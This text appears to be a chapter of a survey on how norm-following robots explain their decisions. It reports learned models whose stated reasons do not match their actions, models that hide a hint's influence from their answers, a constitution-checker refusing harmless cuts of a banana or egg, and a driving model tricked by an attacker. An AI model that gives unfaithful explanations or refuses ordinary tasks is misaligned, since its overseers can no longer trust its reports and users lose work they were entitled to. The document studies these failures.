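The program can translate only a small fragment of the logic. Each norm must have a single "always" or "eventually", followed by a list of facts joined by "and". Only one of the people or objects in a fact can be unspecified, so the robot can say that Bob must not injure anyone, but it can't say that nobody may injure anyone. It also can't say that it must always report any damage it causes, because that norm puts an "eventually" inside an "always". Norms about apologising or making amends often have this form. The team doubts that every formula has a coherent English version.

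### Changing the norms in conversation

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose norms users can change by talking to it. "You must" adds a norm, and "you may" can remove a prohibition. With "suppose", the user can ask what the robot would have done under different norms without changing them. For example, when asked to suppose that it did not have to bring everything home, the robot replies that it would have left the store and broken no rules. The user can then adopt the change by saying "make it so".

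New norms automatically outrank old ones, which is risky. Suppose the user is annoyed about the watch and tells the robot again that it must leave the store holding everything. This instruction now outranks the rule against stealing, so on its next trip the robot will buy one item and steal the other. The team suggests making some moral norms impossible to remove, but that would not help here because nobody has removed the rule. They also suggest that the robot could show the user what it would do with the new norm at different priorities. This would work better because the user would see the theft before it happened.

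Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, also consider how specific each norm is. In their example, Karli lets an AI agent share her medical records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The narrower prohibition is an exception to the permission, whichever she gave first. But if she tells the agent to share her health conditions with her children and later forbids it to share any medical records, the broad prohibition cancels the earlier instruction.

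Under the same rules, an order to bring everything home would not override the narrower ban on taking unpaid goods, even if the order was more recent. The robot could also tell the user which of their statements had settled the conflict. However, norms in this system can only block or permit a plan. "You must tell my children" has the same effect as "you may tell my children", so an agent that never told them would have no violation to explain.

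A system can also resolve a conflict by abandoning one of the norms. The 2025 paper *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* assumes that the agent must drop a norm permanently and decide which one. A shopping robot that had dropped the instruction to bring everything home would have no violation to report when the user asked about the watch. The robot that Kasenberg and colleagues describe keeps the instruction, so it can tell the user about the violation.

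### When outcomes are uncertain

The shopping robot can always predict what each action will do. If a purchase could fail, the question "what would have happened if you had bought the watch?" would have several possible answers, but the method compares only one alternative with what happened. The method is also slow. Even if the record for each norm had only two settings, ten norms could multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz called the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains" in their slides for *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*.

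An earlier planner could handle uncertain outcomes, but it did not explain its decisions. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, tested it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four weighted norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are talking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

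The robot can suspend a norm for one step at a time, and each suspension adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The planner multiplies penalties by 0.99 for every step that passes, so later ones count for less.

In one test, broken glass is on the floor, and a person in the next room has a 0.125 probability of walking in at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums the glass.

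In another test, the person is on the phone and the robot can warn them about the glass. The probability that they are still talking when the robot arrives is 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The penalty for leaving the glass forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

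The robot would have trouble justifying this choice because it depends on how much the planner discounts later costs. If the planner multiplied later costs by 0.995 instead of 0.99, leaving the glass forever would cost 200 and the total would be 203.98. The robot would then vacuum up the glass and damage itself, even though its norms and their weights were the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. The later explanation system avoids the problem by recording only whether the robot broke each norm, without counting the steps or discounting them.

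When outcomes are uncertain, a robot may also have to explain a good decision that turned out badly. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* considers this using the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so his overall chance of dying is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies and a 0.1 chance that both die. The expected number of deaths is 0.84 if he waits and 0.15 + 0.15 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 if he takes the insulin.

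The method treats objections made in hindsight as attacks between arguments, and an attack succeeds only if another choice also looked better in advance. If Hal waits and dies, a utilitarian can object that taking the insulin looked better in advance, but not if he takes it and dies anyway, because waiting looked worse. A robot could use this distinction to explain that a bad outcome came from bad luck and not from a bad choice. Someone who holds an absolute rule against stealing can still object to taking the insulin, even if both people live.

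In a more detailed simulation, the planner has Hal steal the insulin when his welfare and Carla's have equal rank. This choice scores 0.109, the probability of an outcome open to objection, summed over the theories. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raises the score to 0.237, but Hal still steals. If the ban allows theft with compensation, he leaves as much money as he can and the score is 0.147. This last run also ranks Carla's welfare below Hal's, which may account for some of the difference.

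A score above zero means that even the best available choice is open to objection. A robot could report this along with its reasons, but the planner does not yet produce explanations. Its designers recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Admitting a wrong choice

When asked which rules it broke, the shopping robot can admit that it did not leave the store while holding the watch, but it can't say that it chose wrongly. It has one answer for when an alternative plan is as good as its own and another for when the alternative is worse. Kasenberg and colleagues left out an answer for a better alternative because they assume that the robot has already found and carried out the best plan.

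This assumption could fail. A planner fast enough for a real shop might produce a plan that isn't the best, as the one used by Krarup and colleagues sometimes did. The robot might also have been mistaken about a price, or dropped the glasses on the way out.

The assumption can fail even in the team's own dialogues. After the shopping trip, a user tells the robot that it must not leave the store. When the user then asks which rules it broke, the robot includes leaving the store, although there was no such rule when it left. If the user asked why it left, the robot would have no way to give the truthful answer, which is that staying is better under the new rule, but the rule came too late.

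Part of the repair looks simple, since the program already lists the violations in both plans. It could check which plan is better and, where appropriate, say "I could have bought the watch as well, and I should have." The robot would also need to record when it received each rule, so that it doesn't say it should have followed a rule it did not yet have.

The repair would not help if the ranking were wrong. If a designer accidentally swapped the two priorities, so that bringing everything home outranked not stealing, the robot would buy the watch and steal the glasses. Asked why it stole them, it would say that leaving them behind would have broken a more important rule. This explanation would be faithful, and by the robot's own norms the theft would be the right choice. If the user asked how leaving the glasses would have been worse, the robot would state its ranking, and the user could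 see the mistake and correct it.

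## Explaining decisions made by learned models

The shopping robot with the swapped priorities could explain its theft faithfully because its explanation came from the same ranking that had produced the theft. Many newer robots have no such ranking. In some, a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, writes the plan. In others, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. Such a model may have billions of numerical settings, and nobody can look up which of them produced a particular decision.

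These models are also good at producing moral explanations. Suppose a hospital robot with a learned model takes the outer corridor and, when the nurse asks why, answers, "I didn't want to wake the patients." The robot may have taken the corridor only because most routes in its training data ran along corridors. It could still give the same answer, because its model learned from what people write, and people often give considerate reasons for such choices.

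Designers have three main ways to get an explanation from such a robot.

| Design | What a person can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A language model narrates the robot's logs | Whether the events in the explanation are in the logs | Why the learned model chose the action |
| A checker compares each proposed action with written rules | Whether the cited rule exists and covers the case | Whether that rule decided the verdict, and why the model proposed the action |
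| The model explains itself | Nothing, without an experiment | Whether the stated reason affected the choice |

### Narrating the logs

Robots record commands, sensor readings and errors, which can later help accident investigators. A language model can also turn these records into an explanation. REFLECT, for example, summarises events from the robot's plan, camera images and sound. It checks whether each step succeeded, then prompts a language model differently depending on the result. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) describe this and similar systems in *HEXAR*, and argue that one language model should not have to explain every part of a robot.

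Their own system has two layers. The lower layer contains "component explainers", each responsible for one or more parts of the robot. The upper layer is a selector that decides which of them should answer. The team built it for a TIAGo, a mobile service robot, in a studio apartment. The robot had five parts to explain, and each explainer used a different method:

- For the task planner, a language model reads the user's instruction, the plan and the status of each step.
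- For navigation, a language model reads the navigation logs after a filter has removed repetitive entries.
- For asking people for help, a causal model works out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed.
- For speech, a fixed template reports that a sentence took too long and was cut off.
- For recommending pizzas, a statistical method ranks the ingredients by their influence on the recommendation.

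If a step failed or the plan was invalid, the selector picks the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model picks an explainer that suits the question.

The team tested the system in 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's way or a person refusing to help. They created each situation deliberately, so they knew the true cause. They used three versions of each task and asked three questions about each version, which produced 180 explanations. They compared these with answers from a single language model that read all the logs, and with answers from a version of the system that ran all five explainers and merged the results.

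| System | Found the true cause | Included a false statement | Found the cause with no false statement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

In one test, the robot could not fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only this reason. The merged version gave it too, but falsely added that the robot had planned badly by not going to the kitchen first. With the same kind of error in a moral explanation, the robot would admit to something it had not done.

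Three of the paper's authors judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced each one. The 180 explanations came from only 20 situations, so the differences are less certain than the statistical tests suggest. The selector chose the responsible part correctly 179 times, but each situation had only one such part, which made the choice easier.

In two of the situations, the robot broke a social norm by approaching someone badly, once because of poor navigation and once because its estimate of the person's position was unstable. HEXAR can report these causes, but it has no explainer for norms, so it cannot explain what was wrong with the approach. A log narrator has the same difficulty with a learned model's choices. If the log shows only that the model chose the corridor, any explanation that mentions the patients is a guess.

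### Checking proposals against written rules

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that designers add to a model's instructions. At Google DeepMind, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated such lists automatically in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Some rules are general, such as respecting other people's privacy and property. Others are specific, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

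To write the rules, the team started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model that can interpret images suggested a danger to add, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the photograph to include it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. Another procedure merged overlapping rules and looked for cases in which a rule gave the wrong result. For example, Asimov's first law forbids injuring humans, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the procedure added an exception for minimising harm.

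The team tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark of everyday scenes, injuries and dilemmas. The model decided whether each instruction violated its constitution, and the team compared its answers with human judgments of whether the instruction was undesirable. In a second condition, the prompt told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but follow the constitution strictly.

| Constitution | Agreement, normal | Agreement, values reversed | Average |
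|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The average of 84.3% is the paper's main result, but most of the improvement comes from the reversed condition. In the normal condition, the best constitution added only about four points. The model therefore probably reached many of its correct verdicts without needing the rules, and by the but-for test, a rule it cited in those cases made no difference. The reversed condition gives better evidence that the rules can influence a verdict. A constitution stating that there were no rules reached only 37.7% there, so the improvement depended on the rules' content.

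The model is prompted to give a reason, suggest a safer instruction and cite the relevant entry in its constitution. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model objects, citing a rule about dealing with fire or electrical hazards. In a live video call, a user asked whether to use a knife on a hand lying on a chopping board. The model objected, citing entry 29, "I should avoid harming living things", and suggested removing the hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, because it classed the banana as fragile, and to cutting an egg, because it classed the egg as a living thing.

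These citations are weaker evidence than they appear. In the chef example, the model gives its verdict before it gives the reason and the rule. The percentages also measure only whether the verdict was right, not whether the model cited the right rule. The citation could be tested by deleting entry 29 and asking about the hand again. If the verdict stayed the same, that entry was not necessary for it.

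A stricter design would check each rule in a separate query and block the action only if a query found a violation. The robot could then truthfully name the rule that blocked the action, but a constitution of 128 rules would need 128 queries for each action. The rules in the best constitution are also long, at roughly 2,300 characters each (about 298,000 in total), so a robot would take minutes to recite one to a nurse. The version with 32 rules has fewer than 400 characters per rule and scored only two points lower on average.

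The results in the table come from questions about text and images, not from robots carrying out instructions. In another test, Sermanet and colleagues used a second model to check driving commands that an attacker had tricked a first model into producing. With some constitutions, the checker caught the dangerous command in all seven situations. It also caught the command every time without a constitution, when its prompt included step-by-step reasoning and a warning about such tricks. So if the checker had cited a rule from its constitution, that would not have proved that it needed the rule to catch the command.

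### Asking the model to explain itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. This text may not reflect how the model decided. ASIMOV-2.0, a successor to the first benchmark, includes an example in which the text did not match the decision.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, showed a model a picture of a smoking rope. The model's instructions forbade it to touch anything hot from friction, and the user asked it to point to the items it could handle. The model wrote that it had to avoid the smoking part of the rope, but then pointed to that part, apparently because it had taken the request to be for items that broke the rule. A person who read only the middle of its reasoning would have expected it to behave safely.

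The same benchmark suggests that models are better at assessing safety in written scenarios than at applying safety limits to a particular robot. Three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. When asked to point to objects that a robot could handle within its physical limits, the models violated those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

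The team then trained a model on 200 examples with a fixed pattern of reasoning: list the objects, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and point to the allowed ones. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the major models they compared it with. Jindal and colleagues call its reasoning interpretable and transparent, but they measured whether its answers obeyed the limits, not whether the marks determined the answers. One test would be to change a mark from "forbidden" to "allowed" and see whether the model then points to that object.

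### Changing the stated reason

Researchers have tested whether the written reasoning of models that drive cars and control robot arms affects what the models do. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a model that writes its reasoning and then issues a navigation command. When they replaced the reasoning with text that did not match the scene but left the camera image unchanged, the model's F1 score, a measure of command accuracy, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they kept the model's own reasoning and only reversed directions such as left and right, the score fell to 16.80%.

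The reasoning clearly influenced the commands, but it had much less influence when the same kind of model had to draw a path to a target. With the mismatched text, the average error in the path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The team also measured this influence directly, as

c = log p(d | v, p, r) − log p(d | v, p, r̃),

where d is the correct decision, v the image, p the instruction, r the model's reasoning and r̃ meaningless filler of the same length. The average was 1.81 for commands and 0.09 for paths. If the logarithms are natural, the reasoning typically made the correct command about six times as likely, but the correct path only about 9% more likely. The same model can therefore give faithful reasons for turning left and nearly irrelevant ones for the exact path it takes, which might pass close to a cyclist.

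Experiments on simulated robot arms also show that a model's written reasoning can influence its actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a model instructions for tabletop tasks that named the wrong objects, which lowered its success rate. Inserting the reasoning the model writes for the correct instructions recovered 47.8 percentage points of that loss. According to *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), which summarises this line of work, the model's actions depended on which objects the reasoning named, but not on the order of its steps or on its spatial terms. If this holds more widely, when a robot writes "I'm going round the ward because the patients are asleep", the word "ward" might affect its actions but the reason might not.

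Letting a model's written reasoning influence its decisions can lower its performance. When Lin and colleagues trained another version of their driving model to choose the command before explaining it, the score rose from 72.14% to 74.50%. On a simulated robot arm, the same change raised the success rate from 67.1% to 69.2%. The team, who work for the carmaker Li Auto, therefore recommend using written reasoning to train capable models but not to steer their actions. An explanation written after the decision cannot have influenced it, though it may still describe the decision correctly. Testing whether it does requires changing the scene instead of the text.

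### Changing the scene

If a robot says it stopped for a child, it should not stop when the child is absent. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests this by removing the object identified in a driving model's reasoning and having the model produce its reasoning and path again. It also edits the reasoning directly, as does *VLADriveBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing driving models.

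In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 recorded driving scenes, then checked whether a model both recognised the hazard in its reasoning and changed its path because of it. One model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up. Another wrote that it would yield but steered without braking.

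The team trained their own model to keep its reasoning consistent. A second program, Pinocchio, compared five pairs of items, including the scene with the model's description of it, and the model's justification with its path. Reasoning passed only if all five pairs were consistent. On ordinary scenes from Germany, this training raised the share that passed from 27.7% to 61.4%. Training for accurate paths alone raised it to 43.4%.

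Foutter and colleagues' model responded correctly in 7.6% of the 66 scenes with added hazards, compared with 4.6% for the strongest competitor. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five successes against three. Another model, Gemini, judged the responses, and no car drove the planned paths.

The paper also notes that consistency is not enough to show that a justification is faithful, because a model could choose its path directly from the image and write a matching justification alongside it. All five pairs would be consistent even if the justification had no effect on the path. Training a robot to sound consistent could therefore make its explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

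### Hidden cues

A different test adds something that might sway the model and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The experiments described here used text-only models answering questions, not robots. In one version, the prompt includes a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B but its explanation doesn't mention the professor, the explanation may have left out what caused the switch.

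*Lie to Me* (2026) found that models can acknowledge a hint in their written reasoning but omit it from their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its written reasoning but in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These figures are approximate because a program identified acknowledgments by searching for keywords. The gap matters for robots because a nurse would normally hear a robot's answer and not its reasoning. Models also acknowledged hints that relied on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. A household robot that gave in to its owner's opinion might therefore be especially likely to give a different reason for its decision.

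The results depend heavily on the judge. In the same study, one automatic judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to consider a fact it had overlooked. If that fact settled the answer, reasoning that cited only the fact would be incomplete but not invented.

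The same test could work for a moral explanation. An experimenter could tell the hospital robot that the ward manager likes quick deliveries, and see whether it switches from the corridor to the ward. If it switched and explained only that the medicine was urgent, it would have given a better reason and left out the manager's influence. The driving and robot-arm experiments described above tested directions, objects and hazards, so they do not show how faithful a robot's moral reasons would be.

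### Explicit models and open environments

Marfil and colleagues argue that deep learning alone cannot give a robot understandable reasons, because the reasons for a black-box model's behaviour are inaccessible. They want explanations to rest on an explicit model of causes and effects. Their argument applies at least as strongly to moral reasons. HERA derives its reasons from a formula, so anyone with the formula can repeat the calculation. But checking a learned model's reason requires an experiment, and the result may not hold in the next situation.

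Sermanet and colleagues give the main argument for learned models, which is that nobody can list every constraint a robot in a home must follow. It must know not to put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with an allergy or hand over a knife blade first. The hospital planner's model left out the patients, but a learned model might have recognised sleeping people as a reason to go round without being told to look for them.

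Designers can combine the two by letting a learned model supply the facts and an explicit program apply the rules. The robot that refused to cut the banana could then say, "I may not cut fragile things, and I classed the banana as fragile." The user would know that the rule was reasonable and the classification was wrong. This works less well for the egg, because whether an egg counts as a living thing that the robot should not harm is itself a moral question, as Sermanet and colleagues point out. If the learned model answers that question, it makes part of the moral decision, and its reasons are the hardest to check.

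## Fitting the explanation to the listener

A faithful reason can still be useless to the person who hears it. One version of the hospital robot counts each patient it wakes as a quarter of a minute's delay, so it still crosses the ward at night. If it wakes a man there, he wants to know at once whether something is wrong. The night nurse, who can change the robot's instructions, wants to know why it didn't take the corridor. If the man falls out of bed in alarm, an investigator will ask days later which routes the robot compared and how much weight it gave to a patient's sleep. The robot has to choose when to speak and what to say to the person present, and its designers have to choose what it records for people who ask later.

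### When to speak

A robot that explains every action is likely to annoy people. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 participants watched 16 videos covering seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and tasks the robot was unable to do, and said whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. Explaining why it had acted was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited far fewer situations. The study found no significant link between these preferences and personal factors such as a participant's general attitude towards robots, so the situation seems a better guide to what people want than the listener's personality.

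*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) turns this into a procedure. A belief-desire-intention robot picks its actions from a library of ready-made plans. Its beliefs are its stored facts about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted. Each plan has a trigger, which is a condition that must hold before the robot adopts the plan, and a body made up of actions and smaller plans. In the paper's example, a user asks a robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is near the cups, but it drives to the dishwasher first because it can't open the closed door with its gripper full.

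The team first asked 33 people from academic institutions to read about household scenarios in which a robot did something unexpected. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, which would raise a probability of 50% to 77%. The participants also rated six kinds of explanation.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
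|---|---|
| The facts that led to the action | 4.38 |
| Those facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

The overall goal probably did so badly as an explanation because the user had set it. "I'm clearing the cups" doesn't help someone who has just asked the robot to clear the cups.

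Wang and colleagues then wrote two algorithms. The first decides which actions need an explanation, and the second selects the content:

1. For every action a, the robot stores a set N(a) of the actions that the user expects to come next. For example, people expect a robot that opens a door to go through it.
2. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks each pair of neighbouring actions. If the second action is not in the set for the first, the robot marks it for explanation and adds it to the set.
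3. Before it carries out a marked action, the robot collects the conditions of the current plan and of the larger plans that contain it.
4. It looks ahead to the first action that will change one of those conditions. It reports the conditions and the actions up to that point.

In the kitchen, the relevant condition is that the dishwasher is closed, and the first action that changes it is opening the door, so the robot can say, "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going over to open it." If the sets are empty at the start, the robot explains everything once and then gradually explains less. Designers can keep separate sets for each user, since someone who didn't hear the order will find more of the robot's behaviour surprising. The team ran the algorithms in a simulated kitchen but has not yet tested the explanations on people.

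This trigger works better for unexpected behaviour than for wrong behaviour. If the robot explains its route to the nurse on Monday, crossing the ward is in her set of expected actions by Tuesday, so the robot wakes four more patients and doesn't mention it. The robot would be least likely to explain a norm violation that it repeated every night. Designers would need a second trigger for any action that breaks a norm or causes a harm the model records, however often it has happened before. They would also have to include the patients in the conditions of the robot's plans, because the second algorithm takes its facts only from those conditions.

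Speaking before the action also gives the listener a chance to intervene. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, similarly study how explanations of robot failures can help people diagnose the problem and help the robot finish its task. If the robot tells the nurse that it is about to cross the ward, she can send it round by the corridor before it wakes the patients. It should send her a message, though, since an announcement in the ward would wake them too.

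### Refusing an order

A robot that refuses an order has to explain itself immediately, and it may have several reasons to choose from. For example, someone might ask it to do something that is both wrong and beyond its abilities. The listener may think the robot could have done it if the robot gives only the moral reason, or that it would have obeyed if it could when it gives only the practical one.

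In a 2025 experiment reported in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues tested which refusals people prefer from a robot. They showed 97 Americans videos of a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing between two people, one of them asleep. The other person told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which made nine different orders. How wrong the order was and how hard it was for the robot varied separately. Each participant saw three of the orders, watched the robot refuse each one in four ways, and chose the best refusal.

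| Content of the refusal | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| Only that the robot cannot do it | 20 |
| That it would be wrong, and why | 132 |
| How likely the robot would be to fail | 13 |
| Both the moral and the practical reason | 126 |

Nearly 89% of the choices included the moral reason, and people split almost evenly over whether to add the practical one. The split hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the movement. One participant who wanted only the moral reason wrote that the robot's ability to throw "should not be the decisive factor". Another participant wanted both because a user might later ask the robot to throw something away and should know that its aim is poor. Others hoped that the practical reason would stop people from asking again.

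The participants had plenty of time to listen, and they already knew from the instructions that throwing was nearly impossible for the robot. The practical reason therefore gave them no new information, and people who don't know the robot might value it more. The participants also rated even the mildest order as fairly wrong, at 4.7 on a seven-point scale, so the experiment shows little about borderline requests.

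All four refusals began with "I cannot do that", even when the robot's only objection was moral. This wording hides any option the user has to override the robot. The experiment did not test the more accurate "I could, but I won't", so it does not show whether people would accept it.

The result also affects how designers build the robot. A planner that checks feasibility first, and stops if the order is infeasible, will never work out the moral reason that most people want to hear. Hanson and colleagues recommend that designers represent moral and practical constraints separately, always include the moral reason in a refusal, and add the practical one selectively. Their data support always including the moral reason better than adding the practical one selectively, because participants gave no consistent sign of when the practical reason was worth adding.

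The strength of the wording matters too. Hanson and colleagues cite a finding by Jackson, Wen and Williams that people like a robot less when its politeness does not match the seriousness of the request. In the cup experiment, the robot called its mildest violation "kind of wrong" and its worst "really wrong". A robot with a moral value function could choose between such phrases by looking up a number, but any mistake in that number would carry over to the wording.

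When the robot has broken a norm, an apology alone is probably a poor substitute for a reason. In *Influence of Different Explanation Types on Robot-Related Human Factors* (2024), a paper on robot navigation, people generally rated explanations that named a constraint on the robot highly and apologetic ones poorly. The same may not be true of a man who has fallen out of bed. He may well want an apology, but the nurse still needs the reason to prevent another fall.

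### Appealing to a rule or a role

A robot that refuses on moral grounds can appeal to the situation ("you are taking an exam") or to a relationship ("I am your teacher"). Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, built a system that can do either. It draws on Confucian role ethics, which derives moral duties from people's roles and relationships. They write a norm as

C ∧ Rel(aᵢ, aⱼ, Roleᵢ, Roleⱼ) ⇒ D Act(a, γ),

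where C describes the situation, Rel gives the relationship between two agents, D makes the action obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and Act says that agent a does γ. For example, if Jesse is taking an exam and the robot is Jesse's teacher, the norm forbids the robot to give Jesse the answers. When someone gives the robot an order, the program collects every norm that forbids the action and whose conditions hold. It then fills in a sentence template with the situation, the relationship, both or neither.

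The team tested the four resulting refusals on 120 people. Each participant watched one refusal in each of four scenes, and the robot had a different role in each scene. Afterwards they rated, among other things, how well they understood the way the robot makes decisions. The last column lists the refusals that did clearly better on this question than a bare "I cannot".

| Robot's role | Order | Reasons that helped |
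|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Tell Riley, the robot's supervisor, to take out the trash | relationship; both |
| Teacher | Give a student an answer during an exam | situation; both |
| Teammate | Bring over a toolbox that Sam is using | situation; relationship; both |
| Friend | Keep Alex from finding out about a meeting | situation; relationship; both |

Across all the scenes, giving some reason was much better than giving none. The evidence on whether the best kind of reason depends on the robot's role is weaker. The data slightly favoured the view that it does not, although ratings of the robot's intelligence and of some kinds of trust suggested that it does. Each participant saw four of the 16 videos, so each video got only about 30 ratings. Each role also had just one scene, which makes it impossible to separate, for example, the effect of being a teacher from the effect of being asked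 for exam answers.

Wen and colleagues doubt that the roles explain the pattern, and the wording of the refusals suggests a simpler account, that people preferred the reason that included the fact that made the act wrong. In the office, the robot appealed to the situation by saying that it was at work and should not give Riley commands there. This left out that Riley is the robot's supervisor, which is what made the order improper. In the exam room, the robot appealed to the relationship by saying that a good teacher should not give students answers. But teachers give students answers all the time, and this reason didn't mention the exam, which made it wrong to do so here.

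Listeners also draw conclusions from what the robot leaves out. If it says "I can't give you the answer because you are my student", it implies that it would help somebody else's student to cheat. Wen and colleagues treat this implication as a danger of the explanation, and want future robots to consider, before they speak, what would follow if the facts were different. But the norm behind the explanation has the same fault, because it applies only when the robot is the student's teacher. If the designers had entered no other norm about exams, the robot really would help another teacher's student. The explanation would then be faithful, and the designers should correct the norm before the wording.

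### What appearance leads people to expect

People also have expectations of a robot before it speaks. For *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots. The robots were Toyota's Human Support Robot, Nao, and Nadine, which looks like a woman. A database that rates robots' human likeness from 0 to 100 scores them about 10, 46, and 97, respectively. Each participant read descriptions of ten chores and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each one, which produced 1,800 explanations.

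Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a mental capacity such as thinking, perceiving or wanting. By this measure, 64% of the explanations were anthropomorphic for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with human likeness was weak (0.18). The measure is also broad, because it counts "The fridge was empty" as a sign of perception, though a thermostat could report a similar fact. The more cautious reading is that people expect any household robot to explain itself by citing facts and purposes, much as a person would, and that its looks make a small difference. Only four explanations mentioned feelings, so hardly anyone expected a robot to say, for example, that it felt sorry for the patients.

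Kopecka and Such found that the more human a robot looked, the less often people expected it to say that a user had told it to act. If a doctor orders a human-like robot through the ward, the nurse may assume that the robot chose the route itself, so the robot should mention the order without waiting for her to ask. This correlation was also weak (−0.16), and they tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so the result needs repeating with more than one robot at each level of human likeness. They also asked people what they expected to hear, which may not be what would help them most.

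Household users ask about much more than chores and the reasons for them, so a short list of prepared answers would not cover their questions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people and sorted them into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

### The ethical black box

Nobody can question a robot about an accident if it kept no record of what happened. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, to continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the robot's internal state. Winfield argues in Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2* (2021) that investigating a robot accident or a near miss is more or less impossible without one.

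Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then drafted an open standard for the recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The recorder can be a separate device or a software module, and it securely records what the robot sensed, what its motors did and what its control system decided. By then the team had built and tested several versions, including one for the small e-puck robot and one for the MIRO robot, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

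Suppose the man in the ward says that the robot ran into his bed. An investigator could first check the sensor readings to see whether the robot detected the bed. If it did, the motor record would show whether it braked. If it braked in time and never touched the bed, the investigator would ask why it was in the ward at all, and the record of decisions would show when it chose that route and whether anyone had ordered it to. The remedy would depend on the findings, and might be a new sensor, a lower speed or a different rule about wards. The robot's own account could not replace these records, because the fault may be in the part that produced the account.

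It is harder to say how much the box should store. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, by Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, proposed experiments to find out what investigators would need. Love and colleagues, who built the HEXAR system, argue for continuous logging of key events in sensing, action and decision-making, because a general record can help explain causes nobody foresaw. But a box that records everything in a hospital ward also records people asleep, undressed or being told bad news.

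### IEEE 7001 and its levels

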